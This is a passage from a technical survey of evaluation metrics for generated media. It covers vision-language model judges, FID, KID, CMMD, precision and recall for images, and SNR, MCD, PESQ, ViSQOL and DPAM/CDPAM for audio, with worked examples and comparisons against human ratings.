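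TPIPS does not separate aspects completely. When the aspect is "number of objects" and the reference shows two ducks, it scores other pairs of ducks above pairs of other things, although it gives a different number of ducks a much lower score. A vision-language model proposed the aspects, so the questions may leave out differences that such models overlook. The network has about 8 billion parameters, compared with 258 million for DreamSim, and takes much more compute to run.

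### Vision-language models as judges

General-purpose vision-language models can judge an output against a reference by following written instructions, without fine-tuning. DreamBench++ gave GPT-4o the reference, the output, a scale from 0 to 4 and instructions to check shape, colour, texture and facial features. GPT-4o first summarised the task in its own words, then gave a score. Averaged over the seven generators, its correlation with people was 83% of the correlation between people, compared with 51% for DINO. The gap was largest on IP-Adapter-Plus images, where GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.41 and DINO's was −0.04.

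Peng and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions. Removing the list of criteria caused the largest drop in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, of 0.09 to 0.23 depending on the generator. Several intuitive additions also lowered agreement. A reminder to ignore the background did so on six of the seven generators, and asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning did so on all seven, perhaps by drawing attention to irrelevant texture and scenery. Updating GPT-4o from the May to the August 2024 version raised its alpha from 79% to 84% of the human level, so scores from different versions of a judge are not interchangeable.

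Because GPT-4o's answers depended on the order of the images, Peng and colleagues had it rate outputs one at a time instead of comparing them. Wang and colleagues' data suggest that separate ratings agree less with people's choices. On the unseen algorithms, GPT-5.4 matched 73.7% of people's choices when it rated each candidate separately and 77.9% when it saw both candidates with the reference. On the viewpoint task, the figures for InternVL3.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, were 23.6% and 86.5%. Direct comparison seems better, provided that the evaluator runs it in both orders and averages the results.

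Judges still miss small differences in a subject. On Shan and Yin's repainted pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a correlation of 0.10 with the correct score, no better than DINOv2. When it scored the outputs of real generators from 0 to 100, nearly all its scores fell between 75 and 95, however badly the subject had changed. *PSR* reports that even GPT-5 was not very sensitive to changes in a subject's appearance and often described things that were not there. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found a related weakness in judgements without a reference. Multimodal language models have much more trouble learning to tell good anatomy from bad, which people do easily. To address judges' weakness on subjects, *DSH-Bench* (2026) fine-tunes one on subject identity, with prompts that put the subject ahead of the overall scene.

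A judge has a clearer advantage when an output can resemble the reference and still be wrong. *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,000 visual puzzles whose answer is an image, such as the missing cell of a pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash compared each output with the reference answer and graded visual quality (15% of the score), structural alignment (20%) and correctness of reasoning (65%), each from 0 to 5. An attractive, well-aligned picture with the wrong answer can therefore score at most 35 out of 100.

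To check the judge, 12 people graded outputs for 500 puzzles without seeing which model had made them. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.766 (Pearson) and 0.711 (Spearman). Qwen3.5-27B, a judge from another company, reached 0.791 and 0.700, so the result is unlikely to depend on a bias in Gemini towards Google's image models. But the correlations pool nine generators of very different ability, and would probably be lower among the outputs of a single good generator.

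| Generator | Judge's score out of 100 | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 59.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview | 53.4 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| GPT Image 1 | 37.6 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.2 | 26.4 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 (video) | 21.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-Image | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | 20.7 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Emu3.5 | 20.7 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
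| BAGEL | 16.8 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

VBVR-Wan2.2, a video generator whose last frame counts as its answer, has the highest DINO and CLIP-I similarity to the reference answers, but the judge gives it only about a third of the best model's score. Liu and colleagues conclude that closeness to the reference does not track correct reasoning. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because CLIP-I ranks the seven image generators in the same order as the judge, except that it reverses Qwen-Image and Emu3.5, which the judge scores almost equally. The two video generators break this pattern because consecutive video frames change little, so the last frame stays close to the input image, and in many puzzles the input already looks much like the answer. The video models' results also leave out the 368 puzzles that require several input images. Many different pictures would be right for those puzzles,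 so similarity to any one of them means less.

The same fault raises the DINO score of a model that copies the sofa from the reference photo of a dog, and the whole-image score of an edit that changes nothing. An evaluator can measure the effect by scoring the unmodified input against the reference answer. If the input scores 0.6 and the model's output scores 0.63, most of the model's score comes from what it left unchanged.

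## Comparing a set of generated images with a reference set

In some tasks, such as solving a puzzle with a correct answer or redrawing the user's own dog, each output has a specific reference. A network that generates new faces has no such reference, and comparing each face with a randomly chosen photograph would mostly measure how much people differ from one another. Evaluators therefore compare the set of generated faces with a reference set, which measures perceptual quality in Blau and Michaeli's sense.

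### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common set comparison for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Its predecessor, the Inception Score, used only the generated images. It gave a high score when a classifier assigned a confident label to each image and the labels varied across the set. FID brings in the real images:

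1. Run every image in both sets through Inception-v3, a network that researchers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Keep the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer as the embedding.
2. For each set, compute the mean embedding and the covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and which of them rise and fall together.
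3. Treat each set as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points with that mean and covariance, and compute the Fréchet distance between the two clouds.

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means, C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Lower values are better. The formula gives the square of the Fréchet distance, and papers report this value without taking the square root.

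If each embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For a reference set with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a generated set with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. With more than one number per embedding, the distance also depends on the covariances between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the reference set and have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated set. The distance is then 0.42, all of it due to the difference in correlation.

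Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and black and white specks, and by mixing in ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in all six cases, while the Inception Score often stayed flat or fluctuated. They describe FID as consistent with human judgement, but in this test they compared it with the amount of damage, not with people's ratings.

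A set score doesn't measure the quality of any single image. If each image is represented by one number and 50,000 generated points match the reference perfectly, moving one of them ten standard deviations away raises the distance from 0 to only about one millionth. A generator with an excellent FID can therefore produce a face with three eyes, and the score can't be used to find it.

### What means and covariances leave out

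FID uses only the mean and covariance of each set, so two sets that match on both get a distance of 0 even if they differ in other ways. For example, a generated set with half its points at −1 and half at +1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard normal distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance between them is 0, even though most of the normal distribution's points are near 0, where the generated set has none. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a mixture of four Gaussians gets a distance of 0 from a single Gaussian.

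Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for every distribution with some spread, there is a different one with the same mean and covariance. Chen also constructed an example from the embeddings of real photographs. With 25,000 images per set, a set whose embeddings formed two clumps scored 2.00, and a second sample of real photographs scored 1.99.

Chen then did the same with pixels, starting from 512 images of random noise and adjusting them until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs outside the reference set scored 58.6. Such images have to be deliberately optimised, so this is weak evidence about ordinary generators, but it is more relevant to the generators that developers now train directly to lower FID.

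### Sample size, resizing and the choice of encoder

Most of the 58.6 for real photographs comes from the small sample. Two random samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and the formula squares the differences, so they always raise the score. In the one-number case, two samples of n points from the same normal distribution have an expected distance of about 3/n, which is 0.003 for 1,000 points. An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. When Chen compared real photographs with other real photographs, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000.

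*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) points out that this bias depends on the generator, so comparisons are unreliable even at the same sample size. Suppose generator A has an FID of 2 + 50,000/N when measured on N images, and generator B has 3 + 20,000/N. With 5,000 images, A scores 12 and B scores 7. With 50,000 images, A scores 3 and B scores 3.4, so the ranking reverses. The paper's remedy, FID∞, computes FID at several sample sizes, fits a straight line against 1/N and extends it to an infinite sample. This would give 2 for A and 3 for B.

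Researchers usually generate 50,000 images, as Heusel and colleagues did, but those in specialised fields often can't. *CrowdH-Edit* (2026), which generates pictures of crowds of pilgrims, computed FID on 261 generated and 261 real images. With so few images, the covariance matrix can describe variation in at most 260 of the 2,048 dimensions, and small differences in FID between methods mean little.

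FID also depends on how researchers resize the images. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) got 5.30 for a face generator whose developers had reported 4.30. They traced the whole difference to the filter used to shrink the real photographs from 1,024 to 256 pixels. That difference is much larger than the gap between the published scores for two of the best generators on the same faces, 2.05 and 2.19. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers prepared their images in the same way.

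The choice of encoder matters even more. Inception learned to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, few of which relate to faces or bedrooms. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affect the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these parts were usually outside the face in portraits and concentrated on a single object in bedrooms. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a related finding that FID is sensitive to how well the generated images match the mix of ImageNet categories, which is misleading for a collection of faces. Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, whose maps covered both the main objects and the overall structure of the image.

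### Fidelity and variety

A generated set can differ from the reference set because its images look wrong or because they are too much alike, and FID combines these faults into one number. If each image is described by a single number and the reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generated set with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 scores 0.25. A set with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, whose points are all plausible but too close together, gets the same score, as does a set with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which is too spread out.

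Precision and recall for sets measure the two faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble something in the reference set, and recall is the share of reference images that resemble something in the generated set. For precision, a generated image counts if its embedding falls inside at least one of the balls drawn around the real embeddings, each of which just reaches that embedding's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall uses the same calculation with the two sets swapped. Stein and colleagues used the standard settings of k = 5 and 10,000 images.

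Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, k is 1, and the real images are at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7. Each one's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so their balls cover the ranges from −1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. Generated images at 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 all fall inside these ranges, so precision is 100%. The balls around the generated images cover only the range from 0.2 to 1.8, which contains one real image, so recall is 20%.

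A single bad generated image can raise recall. If the last generated image is at 4 instead of 1.5, it resembles nothing in the reference set, and precision falls to 80%. But its nearest neighbour is 2.8 away, so its ball stretches from 1.2 to 6.8 and contains the real images at 2 and 6, which raises recall to 60%. A later measure, coverage, avoids this by drawing balls only around real images and measuring the share that contain a generated one. Coverage is 60% whether the last image is at 1.5 or 4.

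Real photographs do not score 100% on precision or recall either. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set with its separate training set and reported a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. A generator called VAR-d30 got 0.82 and 0.59, so its images were more typical than real photographs and less varied. A precision above that of real photographs is therefore not a sign of better images. Stein and colleagues also found that high precision did not consistently go with images that people took for real, even with encoders for which a low Fréchet distance did.

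The weight FID gives to fidelity relative to variety depends on the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. The images generally improved with more steps according to ImageReward, a model that predicts people's preferences. FID also improved when the reference set was a collection of faces, but it got worse when the reference set was ImageNet or either of two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Flickr30K.

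Lee and Pak explain this by how tightly packed the reference images are in embedding space. With the celebrity faces of CelebA-HQ as the reference, precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall for almost none. With ImageNet, recall accounted for 95% and precision for 69%. The pattern also held when they replaced Inception with DINOv2 and when they replaced the Fréchet distance with another distance. The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested, because the study covers one generator and six reference sets and had no human ratings of the images. Still, it weakens the case for treating a lower FID on COCO as a sign of better-looking images.

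FID cannot detect copying either. A generator that reproduced its training images exactly would get an FID of about 0, because the training set is usually the reference. Stein and colleagues found that most of the generators they tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, had memorised some training images. Three existing metrics for memorisation did not detect it reliably, and Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly.

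### MMD, KID and CMMD

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets without reducing each to a mean and a covariance. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings:

MMD² = average k(real, real′) + average k(generated, generated′) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, a real image is on average as similar to a generated image as it is to another real one, and the three terms cancel. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²), MMD can detect any difference between two distributions. The parameter σ sets how far apart two embeddings can be and still count as similar. For the points at −1 and +1 and the standard normal distribution, with σ = 1, the terms are 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.551, so MMD² is about 0.044, whereas the Fréchet distance was 0.

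The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), is the squared MMD between Inception embeddings with a cubic kernel, k(a, b) = (a · b / 2048 + 1)³. This kernel compares only means, variances and skewness. The points at −1 and +1 and the normal distribution are both symmetric around 0, so they have the same skewness and KID is 0 for this pair too.

KID's main advantage over FID is that it has no sample-size bias. Its standard formula never pairs an image with itself, so it averages 0 for two samples from the same source, and individual estimates can be slightly negative. *Demystifying MMD GANs* showed that no estimator of FID is unbiased. KID estimates can still be noisy, though. In one of Chen's simulations with 100 points per set, KID detected 5% to 25% reductions in spread less than a quarter of the time. Papers usually average KID over many subsets to reduce this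 noise. *CrowdH-Edit* used 50 random subsets of 200 images, but it drew them all from the same 261 images, so averaging could not add information about the generator.

KID still depends on Inception, but CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses CLIP embeddings and a Gaussian kernel. *M3-Score* summarises their argument that FID can contradict human evaluators and even improve when images are distorted, whereas CMMD behaved consistently in the same tests. *M3-Score* adds that CLIP was trained on natural images, so it may suit medical scans no better than Inception does.

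CMMD usually sets the kernel width σ to 10. If the embeddings have length 1, as CLIP's usually do, no two can be more than 2 apart, so the kernel always lies between 0.98 and 1. CMMD is then almost exactly one hundredth of the squared distance between the two average embeddings. With these settings, it loses most of MMD's ability to detect differences in the shape of the distributions, and its advantage over FID must come mainly from CLIP.

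Chen proposes ZID, which combines several kernel and neighbour statistics. Unlike FID and KID, it includes a test of whether the difference between the sets could be due to chance, and a sign that shows whether the generated set is too narrow or too spread out. The test pools the two sets, repeatedly reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random, and recomputes the score each time. None of 499 random relabellings scored as high as the true labels for the optimised noise images, while about a third did for the held-out photographs. Chen designed ZID and chose the tests, but anyone can apply the relabelling to an existing metric.

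### What papers report now

FID is still the standard measure. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, from January 2026, calls it the most popular metric and notes that researchers often use it without considering its limitations. *M3-Score* reports that it is also the most used metric for generated medical images. Yang and colleagues describe the common ImageNet protocol, which compares 50,000 generated images with statistics of the training set, and they also report the Inception Score, precision and recall. Other papers, including *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) and *AtteConDA* (2026), add CMMD. Papers now often use newer encoders as well, but these have not replaced Inception.

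On ImageNet, FID no longer distinguishes good generators from perfect ones. The validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, and many recent generators score below 1.5. Yet when Yang and colleagues had people choose between real photographs and images from their strongest generator, whose FID was 0.77, people preferred the photographs.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose dividing the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by the validation images' distance from it, so real photographs score 1 by definition. They compute this ratio with six encoders, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, and average the results. The generator Drift-L has a better FID than real photographs, at 1.43, but its average ratio is 10.5. The average depends heavily on the choice of encoders. For one small generator, the ratios ranged from 1.9 to 31, and CLIP and SigLIP 2, which both learned from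 captioned images, accounted for two thirds of the total. The ratio keeps the Gaussian assumption, and Yang and colleagues do not present it as a replacement for human evaluation.

### Agreement with people

The largest comparison with human judgement is still the one by Stein and colleagues, who tested 41 generators trained on four collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms and faces. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. Each generator's score was the human error rate, the share of images that people misjudged.

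Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric using Inception correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs, yet GANs often had the better FID. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely removed this disagreement. With the same encoder, FID∞, KID and the ordinary Fréchet distance ranked the models almost identically, so changing the encoder mattered much more than changing the distance.

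Some disagreement is expected because the human error rate measures only realism, while FID also measures variety. Stein and colleagues included a diffusion model, DiT, at two settings. The stronger setting produced more convincing but much less varied images, and FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. People looked at one image at a time, so they could not have noticed the loss of variety. But lack of variety does not explain the main result, because GigaGAN, a GAN, produced less varied images than most of the diffusion models and still had a better FID than many of them.

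Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, studied one GAN at 24 stages of its training on faces, during which its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. Twenty participants saw 720 photographs and 720 generated faces (30 from each stage) for 350 milliseconds each and judged whether each one was real.

People called the faces real more often as FID fell. In a regression, the odds of a "real" answer were about 27% lower for each extra point of FID. Participants also took longer to reject faces from the later stages, which suggests that they were less sure. Individual judgements varied a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.30.

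Nierula and colleagues then looked for faces where FID and people disagreed, and found that many of these disagreements involved glasses or skin texture. People rejected some faces from stages with a low FID because the glasses were badly drawn, and accepted some from stages with a high FID because the glasses were convincing. This analysis gives every face the FID of its stage, but FID scores a whole set, and some faces in any set will be better than others. The finding therefore shows which details people rely on, but not that FID misjudged those faces. The study better supports its result that FID tracks the progress of one generator, which is compatible with Stein and colleagues' finding that FID ranks different kinds of generator badly.

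*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison of several metrics, proposes one based on the sliced Wasserstein distance. The metric projects all embeddings onto a random direction, so that each image becomes one number, and sorts the numbers in each set. It then pairs them by rank, averages the squared differences, and repeats this for 512 directions. In one dimension, a set split equally between −1 and +1 has a squared distance of 0.40 from the standard normal distribution, although both have the same mean and variance. The advantage over comparing only means and variances is probably smaller for real embeddings, because random mixtures of hundreds of features tend towards a bell curve. APEX has versions that use CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings.

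Gallegati and colleagues tested metrics against human ratings in two ways. In the first test, they damaged images from five collections, including faces, X-rays and satellite pictures, in six ways at five strengths. People saw each damaged image next to its original and rated the difference from 1 to 5. The 900 ratings covered 142 of the 150 combinations of collection, damage type and strength, with a median of four ratings each. The second test used 2,982 generated images from an existing database with human ratings. These images came from ten settings of six models, the newest of which was SDXL. The researchers compared groups of them with COCO photographs. The table gives Spearman's correlation with people's ratings in each test, with the sign set so that higher is better.

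| Metric | Encoder | Distance | Damaged images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | Fréchet | 0.847 | 0.371 |
| KID | Inception | MMD, cubic kernel | 0.807 | 0.126 |
| CMMD | CLIP | MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.804 | 0.626 |
| DINO+MMD | DINOv2 | MMD, Gaussian kernels | 0.649 | 0.707 |
| APEX-CLIP | CLIP | Sliced Wasserstein | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| APEX-DINO | DINOv2 | Sliced Wasserstein | 0.812 | 0.705 |
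| LPIPS | AlexNet | Paired comparison | 0.922 | 0.747 |

On damaged images, FID does as well as any other set comparison. LPIPS does best, as expected, because each damaged image has its own original to compare with. The task is easy, though, because every metric tends to rise with the strength of the damage. The raters also had three practice trials that displayed this strength as the reference score, which taught them to rate by it.

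On generated images, the metrics that use CLIP or DINOv2 perform much better than FID and KID, which is consistent with Stein and colleagues' findings. When the encoder is the same, APEX's new distance makes almost no difference here. CMMD and APEX-CLIP perform about equally, as do DINO+MMD and APEX-DINO.

The size of the gap is less certain. The correlation covers 20 groups, but these are the same images sorted separately by generator, by rated quality and by how well they match the prompt. The generator groups have about 300 images and the others about 600. FID falls as samples grow, so its scores for the two sizes are not comparable, which probably lowers its correlation. KID doesn't have this bias and still did worse, so Inception's embeddings are probably part of the cause too.

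LPIPS has the highest correlation on generated images too, although the database has no originals and Gallegati and colleagues paired each generated image with an unrelated photograph. Such a pairing cannot measure whether the content is right, so LPIPS must be responding to something simpler, perhaps sharpness or contrast, that separates the older generators in this collection from the newer ones. Current generators differ much less in such obvious ways, so a correlation of 0.7 on this test is weak evidence that a metric could rank them.

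## Comparing one audio clip with a reference clip

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, usually between 8,000 and 48,000 per second. The simplest way to compare an output with its reference is to subtract one list from the other, as MSE does with pixels. Audio engineers usually report the result as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σ x² / Σ (x − y)² )

Here x is the reference and y is the output. At 0 dB, the error is as strong as the recording itself.

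Suppose the reference x is a steady 1 kHz tone, which completes one cycle per millisecond, and the output is the same tone delayed by half a millisecond. The two sound the same, but the peaks of one line up with the troughs of the other, so the output equals −x. The error is x − (−x) = 2x, which has four times the power of the signal, so the SNR is 10 log₁₀(1/4) ≈ −6 dB. A silent output would score higher, at 0 dB. The one-pixel shift that turns a checkerboard into its negative causes the same problem in images.

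A common variant, scale-invariant SNR, first multiplies the reference by whatever factor best fits the output, so a change of volume does not affect the score. For the half-millisecond delay, the best factor is −1 and the score is perfect. For a quarter-millisecond delay, no factor improves the fit and the score is minus infinity, although listeners hear the same tone in both cases.

Waveform error is the right way to check that a rewritten decoder returns exactly the same samples. It is a poor guide to quality because modern codecs can produce good speech without preserving the waveform, as Hines, Skoglund and colleagues (2015) point out in *ViSQOL*.

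### Spectrograms, the mel scale and alignment

Most audio metrics therefore start from a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency in short, overlapping windows of the recording, called frames. For speech, frames are typically 32 milliseconds long and start every 16 milliseconds. The spectrogram discards each frequency's phase, its position within the cycle, so the delayed tone and the original have the same spectrogram.

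People distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones, and many programs group frequencies on the mel scale to reflect this:

mel = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

The range from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz spans 521 mels, but the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only 138. In a mel spectrogram covering 0 to 8,000 Hz, half of the bands lie below about 1,770 Hz.

Subtracting two spectrograms tolerates tiny delays, but changes in phase make the strengths in a spectrogram vary at random, as Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) note in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*. When two clips are nearly identical, this variation can outweigh the difference that people hear.

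Longer delays need alignment. If the whole output is late by a fixed amount, a program can slide it along until it fits best. If the delay changes during the clip, as in an internet call, the program has to align each piece separately. If the speaker talks faster or slower, it can use dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of two clips in order:

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min( D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) )

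In dynamic time warping, c(i, j) is the difference between frame i of the reference and frame j of the output, and D(i, j) is the smallest total difference from matching all frames up to those two. Suppose one number describes each frame, the reference is 1, 5, 2 and the output is 1, 1, 5, 2 because the speaker held the first sound longer. Comparing the first three frames position by position gives errors of 0, 4 and 3. Warping matches both 1s in the output to the single 1 in the reference, so the total error is 0.

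### Mel-cepstral distortion

Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD), which Robert Kubichek proposed in 1993, is a traditional measure for synthetic speech. For each frame, a program takes the logarithm of the mel spectrum and rewrites it as a sum of smooth waves. It keeps the first dozen or two coefficients, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum and so depend on how the speaker's mouth and throat shape the sound. It usually drops the very first coefficient, which mostly reflects loudness. It then aligns the clips with dynamic time warping and averages the following over the matched frames:

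MCD = (10 / ln 10) √( 2 Σ (c_d − c′_d)² )

If two coefficients differ by 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest are equal, the frame contributes 4.34 × √(2 × 0.25) = 3.07 dB. The result depends on how many coefficients the program keeps, so MCD figures from different papers are often not comparable.

MCD is suited to comparing two systems that imitate the same speaker reading the same sentences. It largely ignores pitch because it drops the coefficients for the fine spectral ripple that carries pitch. Warping removes timing errors along with harmless differences in tempo. A monotone reading with odd pauses can therefore score well.

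### PESQ and POLQA

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts the MOS that listeners would give to a telephone recording. ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) defines it for narrow-band handset calls and speech codecs, where the sound covers a band of only 3.1 kHz. It works as follows:

1. Bring both recordings to the same level and filter them as a telephone handset would.
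2. Estimate the delay of each stretch of speech and line the recordings up.
3. Convert both into loudness over time in frequency bands modelled on the ear, and ignore differences too small to hear.
4. Add up the remaining differences, called disturbance, in two ways. The total d treats additions and losses alike. The total d_A gives more weight to sound that the system added, such as noise, because listeners find it more annoying than missing sound.
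5. Compute 4.5 − 0.1 d − 0.0309 d_A, and map the result to the MOS scale.

With d = 10 and d_A = 20, the raw score is 4.5 − 1 − 0.62 = 2.88.

POLQA, which ITU adopted in 2011, can handle speech that a network has stretched or compressed in time, which PESQ could not. According to Hines and colleagues, it also estimates the output's sample rate, removes faint noise from the reference and adjusts its timbre before comparing, and runs its model of hearing four times with different settings. A second mode covers 50 to 14,000 Hz. ITU withdrew PESQ on 5 January 2024 and refers users to POLQA, but researchers still report PESQ scores.

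### ViSQOL

Hines and colleagues built ViSQOL for internet calls. It treats spectrograms as images. It cuts the reference spectrogram into patches of about half a second and drops those without speech. For each remaining patch, it finds the most similar part of the output's spectrogram. It repeats the search with the patch lengthened and shortened by 1% and 5%, and keeps the best score.

The similarity measure, NSIM, is SSIM without its contrast term, which added almost nothing in earlier tests on speech. It multiplies the luminance and structure terms in windows of three frames by three frequency bands. ViSQOL averages the similarities over all patches and converts the average z to a predicted MOS with a curve fitted to listeners' ratings:

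MOS = 158.7z³ − 373.6z² + 295.5z − 75.3, limited to the range 1 to 5

A similarity of 0.6 gives about 1.8, and 0.9 gives about 3.7. Hines and colleagues show three damaged copies of one word with the same root mean squared error. Listeners rated them 3.7, 3.5 and 3.3, and their NSIM scores were in the same order, at 0.797, 0.696 and 0.677.

They also played ten sentences up to 15% too fast or too slow, which also shifts the pitch, and asked ten listeners to rate them. At 5%, the ratings hardly fell. ViSQOL predicted a slow decline and POLQA none, but PESQ's score dropped almost to 1, the bottom of the scale. At 10% to 15%, listeners gave ratings between 2 and 3, as ViSQOL predicted, while PESQ and POLQA gave 1. The test is too small for exact comparisons, but PESQ's error at 5% is large enough to be clear.

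ViSQOL's second mode handles music and other sound. *ViSQOL v3* (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports problems that teams at Google had with earlier versions. When the reference was nearly silent, background noise too faint to notice produced very low scores. On codecs running at 6 to 18 kilobits per second, far below the rates in the training data, a clip more similar to the reference could get a lower predicted MOS. The new version sets a floor for silence, aligns patches more finely and maps similarity to MOS more smoothly.

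PEAQ is the ITU standard for measuring the quality of general audio. *Can we still use PEAQ?* (2022) compared it and several other measures with listeners' scores and found weak correlations for all except ViSQOL's audio mode.

### DPAM and CDPAM

DPAM, the metric that Manocha and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes its design from LPIPS. Unlike LPIPS, it does not scale the activations to length 1 first, and it adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones:

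D(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / TₗCₗ) ‖ wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(y)) ‖₁

Here Fₗ denotes the activations of layer l, Tₗ and Cₗ are the layer's numbers of time steps and channels, wₗ lists its channel weights, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

To train it, Manocha and colleagues asked listeners whether two speech recordings were exactly the same or different, and collected about 55,000 answers. One recording was a copy of the other with added noise, echo, compression or similar damage. Heavy and very light damage produce obvious answers that teach a network little, so after each answer their program estimated the listener's just noticeable difference and set the next copy's damage to that level. As intended, the answers split almost evenly between "same" and "different". During training, the team added a quarter of a second of silence to some clips so that the network would learn to ignore delay.

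The network that learned only from these answers correlated best overall with existing MOS tests. Keeping a sound-classification network fixed and fitting only the channel weights did worse on all three tests. In LPIPS, by contrast, reweighting a fixed network was the safer choice. The audio classifier had learned to recognise acoustic scenes and household sounds, which may be a poor basis for judging speech.

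DPAM's training data covers only small differences. For *CDPAM*, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) added about 30,000 human judgements of which of two clips sounds closer to a reference. They first trained an encoder, without human judgements, to represent the words in one half of its embedding and the acoustic conditions in the other. CDPAM's distance uses only the acoustic half.

The table gives Spearman's correlation with listeners' ratings on eight sets of speech recordings, after averaging the scores for each speaker and condition.

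| Recordings | MSE | PESQ | ViSQOL | DPAM | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic words inserted into speech | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Neural speech generators | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Restored high frequencies | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Echo removal | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Noise and echo removal, neural | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
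| Separated sound sources | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Voice conversion | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Noise removal, older methods | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

PESQ and ViSQOL work well for large differences but poorly for subtle ones. When listeners chose which restored recording was closer to the reference, PESQ matched only 38.1% of their choices, worse than guessing. DPAM matched 87.7% and CDPAM 75.9%, so the extra training made CDPAM somewhat less accurate on barely audible differences.

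CDPAM's advantage on the neural speech generators is less certain. Its developers report that it matched 88.5% of listeners' choices and PESQ matched 67.1%, but the 2020 paper reported 88.6% for PESQ on what appears to be the same test.

### Neural codecs and vocoders

A neural codec compresses sound into a short code with one network and regenerates the sound with another. A vocoder is a network that produces a waveform from a compact description, such as a mel spectrogram or a codec's code. Both must generate fine detail that the code or description lacks, and Chinen and colleagues warned in 2020 that existing reference-based metrics worked poorly on such systems.

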